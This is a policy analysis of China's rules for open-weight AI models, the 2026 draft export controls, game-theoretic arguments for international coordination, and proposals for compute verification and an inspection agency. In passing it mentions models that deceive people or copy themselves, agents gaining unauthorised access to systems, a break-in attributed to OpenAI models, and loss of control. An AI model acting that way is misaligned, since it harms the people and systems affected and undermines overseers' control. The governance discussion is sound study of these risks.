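China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to assess. Eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, damaging the country's image, and promoting terrorism or obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the rest. At least 400 questions must therefore concern core socialist values.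 A similar national standard followed in 2025.

The standard also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Many of the acceptable questions are about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

The standard's 31 risks do not include helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Its introduction lists both as dangers developers should watch for, along with models that deceive people or copy themselves. But the standard sets no test for any of these, so a model could pass and still write working exploits.

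The Interim Measures also exempt developers that do not serve the public in China, so uploading weights for foreigners does not in itself require registration. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop open releases. A dissident could run a model privately, but would still have to reach other people over platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they write.

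### Why companies publish weights and the state lets them

Z.AI kept its flagship model closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, as saying that the success of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 changed the minds of Z.AI's leaders. They saw that a company could become famous by giving a model away and then earn money from API access and partnerships. Li also said that Z.AI had to be open to enter the American market, where "people just don't accept your API". An American company that distrusts a Chinese server can run the weights on its own hardware.

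A shortage of chips also pushes companies toward open-weight releases. Webster notes that a developer with few chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model, whereas users of an open-weight model supply their own hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

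Companies with plenty of servers have less reason to publish their models' weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, released the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about API revenue. Alibaba did publish the weights of its top model in the 3.8 series, but like Moonshot it now wants a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to the model.

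The state has its own reasons to support open weights. Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to a published model, which helps them compete with Nvidia. Government offices, banks and the army can run a published model offline, on classified data, without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut them off. Cheung and Wang emphasize this last reason. It explains why Beijing wants Chinese institutions to have the weights, but it hardly explains why Beijing would want them released to everyone, since Moonshot could supply a ministry privately.

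Influence abroad better explains why Chinese models are released worldwide. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules".

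Some people in the industry also think the danger is small. A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. That may be true of threats to the Chinese state, but criminals need much less computing power. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

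Beijing may also be relying on Americans to encounter new dangers first. If American models are some months ahead, Chinese officials should be able to see what dangers emerge there before deciding whether to block the next open release. This is a sensible way to watch for a capability that appears in American models first and Chinese models later, but it offers no protection from one that spreads in a published model before anyone notices it.

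### From "tiered governance" to export controls

Chinese scholars had argued for years that the state should treat open models differently depending on how dangerous they are. In May 2026, at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a three-tier version. Developers of basic technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment before release. Companies would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security.

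Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help someone synthesise biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Proposals like these became known as "tiered governance". They came from academics, so they show what was under discussion, not what the government had decided.

The first sign of official action came on 7 July, when Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. The report relied on three unnamed people, who said any limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether the limits would take effect.

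Ten days later, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster argues convincingly that this was not a decision in favour of open weights, though many listeners took it as one. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Xi next spoke about risk and keeping AI controllable, and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control.

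On 27 July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster prepared the public for limits by explaining the logic of tiered governance. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 the same day, and officials allowed the release, which was the most capable open-weight release so far.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued a draft in Announcement 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

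### What the October draft would control

Six of the AI entries are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to the law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). A company could not export a prohibited technology at all, whereas it could export a restricted one with a licence. For large models, the main entry covers the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture and methods for faster training and use. They would need a licence if

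training compute ≥ 10^26 FLOP, or parameters ≥ 2 trillion, or capability ranks in the global top ten

JT&N and ChinaTalk (2026) both read the draft as controlling any model that meets one of its conditions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives the impression that a model must also have been trained on "important data", roughly information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. The law firms treat training on such data as a separate ground for control.

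The compute condition uses the same threshold as the American state laws, 10^26 FLOP. As of October, no released Chinese model was thought to have passed it, and the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimates.

The parameter condition affects China's developers much sooner, because it counts inactive parameters too. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its name indicates that 95 billion are active. By the 6ND formula, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, but it exceeds the two-trillion-parameter line regardless of how much it is trained. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the line, including Kimi K3. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, so more will follow. However, a developer could stay under the line by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

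GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came closest to Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits, is below two trillion. It would need a licence under this entry only if it ranked in the top ten.

That ranking is a very loose relative threshold. The draft refers to evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms in China or abroad, and a model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or usage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash might qualify because it tops OpenRouter's usage chart, even if many models are more capable. The draft doesn't specify a ranking body, and leaderboards often rank models differently.

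The law firm Akin reports in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the condition applies to a model's ranking at the time of export. A model that nobody outside the company has used or tested has no rank, so a developer that published the weights on the first day might avoid the condition. A developer that first offered the model as a service, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 for 11 days, would give the leaderboards time to rank it.

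Other entries address danger more directly. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it reaches certain scores and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need only a licence, since defenders use it too. It is unclear whether the prohibition covers a general-purpose model that happens to write good exploits. JT&N thinks a technology's intended use may matter as well as its abilities, which would make a general-purpose model less likely to be prohibited.

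The prohibited list would also include models that companies train on "core data", a more sensitive class than important data, and then offer as services. If the data is important but not core, the developer needs a licence unless the data is lawfully public or, under further conditions, makes up no more than 0.1% of the total. These controls can apply to the weights even when the data never leaves China.

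None of the draft's AI entries deals with biological weapons. Its biomedical part would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but a model that could explain those techniques to a novice would need a licence only if it were large, highly ranked or trained on sensitive data. Huang's list would have covered such a model directly.

### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

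The ministry's published answers to questions, which ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces, say that control depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. On that basis, the ministry would treat the ways of selling or sharing a restricted model differently:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or subscription software | Outside the controls |
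| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Published weights | Licence, meant to be automatic |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Other servers abroad | Licence |

The controls do not cover access through an API, because the weights stay with the developer. They also do not cover technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or an academic paper. Whether they cover the act of publishing is less clear. The offer of an automatic licence implies that publishing a restricted model is an export, since a company would otherwise need no licence. But MOFCOM's list of events that require registration does not mention open release. It covers the sale of technology to a foreign buyer, permission to use it abroad, a change to a foreign owner or controller, and anything the ministry later adds.

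An open-weight licence gives foreigners permission to use the model, and JT&N counts licensing weights abroad among the cases that already need registration. But the registration form suits open releases poorly because it includes a question about the recipient, and an open release has no particular recipient. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk.

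Under the draft, a developer needs an ordinary licence to put a restricted model on one foreign company's servers but can get an automatic licence to publish the same weights worldwide. Once the weights are public, the controls no longer apply to them. If the aim were only to keep dangerous models from attackers, the stricter requirement would apply to publication.

The automatic licence applies only to restricted technology, so a company apparently could not publish anything on the prohibited list. The draft does not make clear what would happen if a company published prohibited technology anyway and then claimed the exclusion for public technology. Companies also have a reason to publish before the rules are final, because anything published by then will stay outside the controls.

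It is also unclear how quickly an automatic licence would be issued. The ministry promises that companies could export almost as soon as they report the export. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. A two-week wait would matter little to a developer that spent months training a model, but it would give officials a chance to find a reason to refuse.

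### What followed the draft

The registration requirement took effect on the day it was announced, and exporters must judge for themselves whether it applies to them. Four days later, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that makes models run more efficiently. DeepInfer is not a model, but Colville thought it might count as restricted technology for speeding up a highly ranked model.

ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that on 22 October the state broadcaster's account said DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax had registered without difficulty and completed their open-source release and overseas licensing. The account did not name the technologies, but its statement suggests that officials treat open release as something to register, and that registration takes days at most.

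Moonshot's next release supports this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, also well above two trillion parameters, became available for download 12 days after launch, compared with 11 days for Kimi K3 before the rule existed.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. In *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a briefing dated 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still calls the additions proposed, though the wording suggests that the firm wrote the briefing before the consultation closed. On 30 November MOFCOM issued final controls on some legged robots, according to ITHome's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026). It used a separate law on goods with military uses, so the date does not indicate when the AI controls will be final. For now,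 companies have to register but do not yet need the new licences.

Developers changed their releases anyway. Ding and Anderson link the draft to the weaker offensive cyber skills of recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, and to Alibaba's decision to announce its latest flagship without releasing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro only a week after the draft appeared, so the draft alone cannot explain that model's weaker skills. But the ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known what was coming. Alibaba had also kept its best model closed earlier in the year, apparently for commercial reasons.

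### Safety, trade leverage or a national asset

The ministry presents the draft mainly as a safety measure. It says that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical systems, and that controls will keep AI "under human control", in the words of Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The cyber entries fit this explanation, as does the exclusion of API access, since a developer can monitor an API. The missing biological entry and the easy licence for open release are harder to explain as safety measures.

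If safety is the main motive, companies will keep publishing most models but will delay or weaken those with strong cyber capabilities. Webster expects officials to step in when risks they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of open release. A disaster traced to a Chinese model could shift that balance quickly, and he compares the blame China would likely face with the blame it faced over Covid.

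China has also used the catalogue as a bargaining tool. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. In recent years most additions have been technologies for processing rare earths or making magnets and batteries, where other countries depend on China. When Beijing wanted to disrupt the supply of rare earths, MOFCOM was slow to issue licences. Colville warns that the ministry could delay or block open-weight releases in the same way.

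Weights are much weaker leverage than rare earths, however, because a factory needs regular shipments, while a downloaded model keeps working. Beijing could threaten only to withhold future models, and American closed models could replace those at a higher price. If leverage is the motive, releases should continue while relations are calm and slow down during a dispute. Some countries might still get new models during a dispute. The ministry has promised extra help with technology exports to members of the new Shanghai-based AI organisation, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

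The draft best fits the idea that Beijing sees advanced AI as a national asset. The controls extend to chip designs, large computing clusters and training methods, which matter far more to a rival company than to a criminal. Registration also applies when a Chinese technology comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects this rule with Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Beijing had the sale reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, it could treat a similar deal as an export.

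State media make the same case openly. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, in Global Times, complains that American investment rules led some funds to make Chinese companies leave China. It describes an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its staff and technology to the United States.

Weights are only part of what a developer owns. A rival that downloads them still lacks the training data, the code and the people, so Beijing can let Moonshot publish a model to win users while stopping it from selling the means to build the next one. On this view, open releases will continue as long as China is behind and gains more from adoption than from secrecy. They would become rarer if Chinese models took the lead or earned substantial revenue through APIs.

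These motives can coexist, and officials who drafted different entries may have had different ones. The ministry's handling of the first powerful cyber model after the catalogue is final will be better evidence of its motives than its statements. Safety or protection of an asset is the more likely motive if it refuses a licence when relations with Washington are good, while leverage is more likely if it approves the model and then delays a harmless one during a tariff dispute.

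### If the strongest Chinese models stayed closed

In July, Transpacifica wrote that Chinese developers supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open models, so a closure would affect the public baseline everywhere. People would keep the weights they had, but the baseline would stop rising until somebody else published a better model.

Suppose the best closed model scores 120, the best Chinese open-weight model 115 and the best open-weight model from any other country 105. The best closed score and the best open-weight score outside China each rise by 15 points a year. If Chinese companies stop publishing weights, the baseline stays at 115 for eight months, until another country's open-weight model reaches that score. By then the best closed model scores 130. The open-weight lag has grown from four months to 12 and stays at 12 if nothing else changes.

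Under a relative rule with no margin, each new frontier model would then be subject to duties for a year instead of four months. Defenders would have much more time to repair software, and a country's safeguards would matter for longer. Neither benefit would apply to capabilities already published, such as GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits.

Several companies could narrow the gap. Mistral has published a trillion-parameter model from France, and Meta became known for open weights through Llama. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) mentions that Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and is working with other developers to widen access to open ones. Nvidia has an unusually strong reason to do so, because people who run their own models need chips. American companies that now build on Qwen or Kimi would also be ready customers. But some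 developers outside China start from Chinese weights, as Rakuten appears to have done with DeepSeek V3, and they would have to find another base model or train their own.

Closed Chinese models would still be available through APIs, which the draft does not restrict. If a regulator counted paid access as public availability, the baseline would not pause. Attackers could also use those APIs if the developers did not police them, and SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 is not encouraging on that point. However, a developer could at least close an attacker's account.

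## Getting major regions to enforce common standards

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest weights, Mistral or Meta could publish an equally capable model some months later, and people everywhere could download it. Any government's rules therefore prevent more harm when other governments have similar ones, and one country without them can undo much of what the others' rules achieve.

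### Why one lax region can defeat the rest

Suppose two regions each choose between strict and lax rules for powerful models. Strict rules reduce a region's result by 3 through audits, delays and lost sales. If either region is lax, someone there publishes a dangerous model, and both regions suffer a harm of 10 because downloads cross borders. Each cell gives region 1's result, then region 2's.

| | Region 2 strict | Region 2 lax |
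|---|---|---|
| **Region 1 strict** | −3, −3 | −13, −10 |
| **Region 1 lax** | −10, −13 | −10, −10 |

If region 2 is strict, region 1 loses 3 by being strict and 10 by being lax, so it should be strict. If region 2 is lax, region 1 suffers the harm anyway, and strict rules only raise its loss from 10 to 13, so it should be lax. The same is true for region 2. Neither region therefore gains by changing alone when both are strict or both are lax, though two lax regions would both be better off if they became strict together. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would comply if it were sure the other would too.

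If a region gains g by being the only lax one, for example by attracting customers from its stricter rival, its payoff is −10 + g. When g is more than 7, this is better than the −3 it would get if both were strict. Being lax is then best whatever the other region does, and both regions lose 10 when they could have lost 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassuring each region that the other will be strict cannot solve it. Solving it requires making strict rules less burdensome or reducing the gain from being the only lax region. Much of the argument over whether China would cooperate is in effect about the size of g.

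A government seldom knows what the other will do. If it thinks the other region will comply with probability p, being strict gives it −3p − 13(1 − p) on average, and being lax gives it −10 + gp. Strictness pays when

p > 3 ÷ (10 − g)

With no gain, the required probability is 30%. A gain of 4 raises it to 50%, and a gain of 6 raises it to 75%. Two governments can therefore begin with modest trust if neither has much to gain from being the only one that doesn't enforce the standards.

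More regions make this harder. If five regions each comply with probability 0.9, independently of one another, the chance that all five comply is 0.9^5, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one is lax and everyone suffers. For a government deciding whether to be strict, the chance that the other four all comply is 66%, well above the 30% needed to make strict rules worthwhile. With thirteen regions, the chance that the other twelve all comply is only 28%, so each government would do better to give up strict rules, even though each of the others is 90% reliable. Fortunately, only a handful of countries have developers that publish models near the frontier.

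The game is also too pessimistic because strict rules have no benefit in it unless every region adopts them. If a region's own rules prevent more than 30% of the harm, the region saves more than the 3 that the rules cost, so it should be strict even if its neighbour is lax. In the earlier example of a four-month delay, safeguards prevented between 15% and 57% of the harm, depending mainly on how well defenders used the time. A government that pays for faster repairs therefore has less need to wait for an international agreement.

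### What the regions enforce

The European Union, the United States and China are strict about different things. The table compares the rules each had in force at the start of December 2026.

| Government | What binds a frontier developer | Testing before release | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Risk evaluation, incident reports and security for models with systemic risk | By the developer | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal order |
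| United States (federal) | No general safety law | Voluntary government tests of closed models' cyber skills | Export-control orders |
| California | Safety reports and incident notices | By the developer | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| China | Security assessment of public services; registration of some technology exports | Compulsory, mainly for political and social content | Keeping an unregistered service off the market |

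The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law, and since August the Commission has been able to enforce its duties for general-purpose models with fines. It does not appear to have fined anyone yet. Four months is short for a first case, so this is weak evidence of reluctance, but foreign developers haven't yet seen how large a fine a breach would bring. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for frontier models stayed in place.

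In the United States, Congress has passed no comparable law, and the federal reviews of new models are voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted in August that companies that were not at the government's briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name his administration prefers for AI. According to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous skills and unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure problems are fixed.

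Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a common testing method. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguards and both claim to have followed the accord. None of the four layers sets a rule for publishing weights, although Meta and Nvidia both publish some of theirs.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" have the four layers. The official would have insisted on "will", because nobody can prove that a company has violated a stated belief. The accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly and work on standards. Those meetings could be the most useful part, because legislators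 could copy a test if the six rivals agreed on one. ABP Live notes that the text allows for some of its provisions to become law.

China has binding rules, but the test it requires before a public launch mostly covers speech, and its proposed export licences are not yet final. A model that can break into a hospital's network could therefore be released in Europe, America and China without any government having tested it for that skill. In Europe the developer would run the test itself, and in America it could volunteer for testing if the model were closed.

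### What outsiders can check

A government's estimate of p depends on whether it can tell who is complying. Compute thresholds give it a weak basis for judging this, because developers report their own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found no independent technical means of confirming a declared figure or detecting an undeclared training run.

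It is difficult to confirm a developer's declared training compute from its electricity use. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days and declares that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site draws 14 megawatts, which the electricity company can measure and an infrared satellite may detect as heat. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they could have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. But the developer can say that the other 2.2 × 10^25 went into experiments and serving customers. An inspector can use the power data to estimate an upper limit on training compute, but not to test that explanation. Ansari adds that no published study has measured how often power data would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

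Cloud companies can see more, because they record which chips a customer rents, for how long and how the chips communicate. Researchers have trained software on such records that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy, but it could still raise many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 large jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six is correct. A developer could also try to hide a run by splitting it among several providers or disguising the pattern of work, and nobody has systematically tested the software against disguise. If the developer owns its data centre, no cloud company has these records.

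The most direct way to measure a chip's computation is with a counter inside it. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are designed for finding faults and are accessed through firmware (the chip's built-in software), so a determined owner could probably falsify the total. One proposed design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works, and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

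Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years to get enough of the chips into use. If work began in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035, by which time more countries may be able to make advanced chips without the counters. Ansari sensibly recommends chips that reveal tampering, since nobody can guarantee that a chip will withstand tampering by a state with a good laboratory. International nuclear inspectors rely on much the same principle.

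*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a method that could give an auditor earlier evidence of an undeclared training run. The auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for such a run. Companies would find this easier to accept because the auditor learns nothing about the work itself, but the auditor can test only chips that the owner has declared.

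Published weights are much easier to examine. A government cannot tell from them how much compute the developer used, but to prevent misuse it mainly needs to know what the model can do. Two hostile governments can each test this without trusting the other, and they can compare hashes to confirm that they tested the same file. However, by the time they can test published weights, everyone else has access to the file too.

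### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one says "AI". Business Standard reports that Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days. If that definition is narrow, the two governments could end up discussing different systems.

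On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would be valuable, but it does not cover civilian models or their weights.

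For now, the incident channel is the most practical result. The United States and China would only promise to warn each other, so it would enforce nothing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they pass it on. The US federal government has not taken the first step, and the reporting duties now in force come from state law.

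The experts VOA interviewed already disagree about which incidents would trigger a warning. Triolo thinks that an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would clearly count under Triolo's test but might not under Chan's. Under either test, Washington could not have sent a warning during the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible.

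The main objection is that the US-China rivalry leaves little room for anything stronger. Washington announced its new chip controls on 16 November, three days before the summit. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

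In the game, talks can raise p, each side's confidence in the other, but they do little to change g. They are therefore useful if both governments would like to be strict and are only afraid of being alone, but much less so if one of them thinks it wins by being lax. Neither government has said enough to show which is true, and talks are an easy way to find out. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

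### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* later counted 38 founding members and reported that China was the first to ratify. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and held its first summit in Beijing in November.

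Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reports that the agreement's members are to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, help one another build expertise, and develop an open-source ecosystem. The agreement excludes military uses. A council of all the members decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by a two-thirds majority of those who vote. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 members make a quorum, and 18 votes are enough if only those 26 attend and all of them vote, so on paper the others could outvote China.

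WAICO's members have little reason to enforce common standards on open weights. Most use models developed in other countries, and many want free Chinese ones. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at the summit called for all countries to have affordable access to models and computing power. The aim of building an open-source ecosystem also gives members reason to favor open release. A rule that kept the most dangerous weights private would go against the membership's interests as well as China's.

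The functions Magliveras lists for WAICO do not include inspecting or punishing developers. He thinks it could still produce binding principles without a new treaty, and that these might influence discussions at the United Nations, where he sees no work on an AI treaty. That is possible, but the absent countries matter more than the procedure. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* reports that no member of the G7 or the EU was among the first signatories. WAICO cannot supply what the game requires, because the United States, the other country with many frontier developers, is not a member.

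WAICO may have more influence on ordinary technical standards. If 38 countries adopted one Chinese method of testing models, companies that wanted to sell there would have an incentive to use it. Any safety benefit would depend on whether the method tested for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the current Chinese standard does not.

### Compatible standards among countries with similar laws

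OpenAI has called for compatible standards. Under these, each government would keep its own law, but the laws would use the same definitions and tests, so an audit in one country would count in another. The most likely members are the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan, whose institutes already test models and in some cases work together. National regulators would enforce the standards. A developer would save money by preparing only one set of evidence, which in the game reduces the cost of being strict.

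The immediate obstacle is that the United States has no federal law on frontier AI for other regions' rules to be compatible with. OpenAI has published a blueprint for one, which includes evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that these duties form a sequence, in which some cannot work until others are in place. For example, two companies' reports are comparable only if somebody has first settled how to run the evaluations. The same problem would be larger between countries, which do not even count training compute in the same way.

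Compatible standards would also not directly constrain Moonshot or Z.AI, but they could help indirectly. A Chinese company that wants European and American cloud providers to sell its model would need to pass a single test for both markets, and would find it harder to play one regulator off against the other. Critics will suspect OpenAI of wanting rules that suit a large company with a compliance department. This is a reason to exempt small developers from the duties, although a common test would be cheaper for them too.

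### Chips in exchange for compliance

If being the only lax region brings a gain of 9, a region with a strict neighbour will choose to be lax, because −10 + 9 is better than −3. If it also loses access to chips worth more than 2, strictness becomes its best choice again, at least while its neighbour stays strict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict access in this way. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier developers. Every chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that chips were still where their owners said.

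The few exporting countries would have to join first. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of sensitive goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Importers would join to get the chips. Unlike the White House Accord, this arrangement would have a real sanction, because exporters could withhold chips without sending police or inspectors to anyone's laboratory.

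The United States already restricts chip exports, but it does not offer to ease the restrictions in return for safety measures. The November rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump suggested the same week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Neither policy depends on how Chinese developers behave, so Beijing cannot get better chips by regulating them well. American officials who see chips as the foundation of their country's lead would be reluctant to allow such an exchange.

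A more basic objection is that developers who follow the leaders need fewer chips. The proposal assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger training runs, and by its own account would be much less attractive if better algorithms changed this. In one troubling example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has apparently already matched xAI's Grok 4 with a small fraction of the compute. Cutting off chips would slow a developer like Moonshot, but perhaps not enough to stop it from publishing a dangerous model a year later. Threatening to do so would also give China one more reason to make its own chips.

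### An inspection agency or a treaty

The agency in that proposal would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check that members follow agreed safeguards. It could begin by testing models and linking the national institutes, then monitor whether countries follow the safeguards, and only later try out inspections of data centres. According to the proposal, this would take years or decades, as it did for the nuclear system.

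The agency would need both the United States and China as members to be worth having. It could enforce rules about dangerous training runs as well as releases, so it is the only option here that would cover an American or Chinese developer's unreleased models. That makes it the most useful arrangement in principle for preventing a loss of control, since the harm can start long before a model is released.

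The objections are serious. Inspectors would see some of the world's most valuable commercial secrets, and some of the same data centres may do military work. On-chip counters could reduce the need for visits, but they do not exist. Trump has rejected global rules. Even governments that favour treaties move slowly. Magliveras found in August that none had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, almost two years after it opened for signature.

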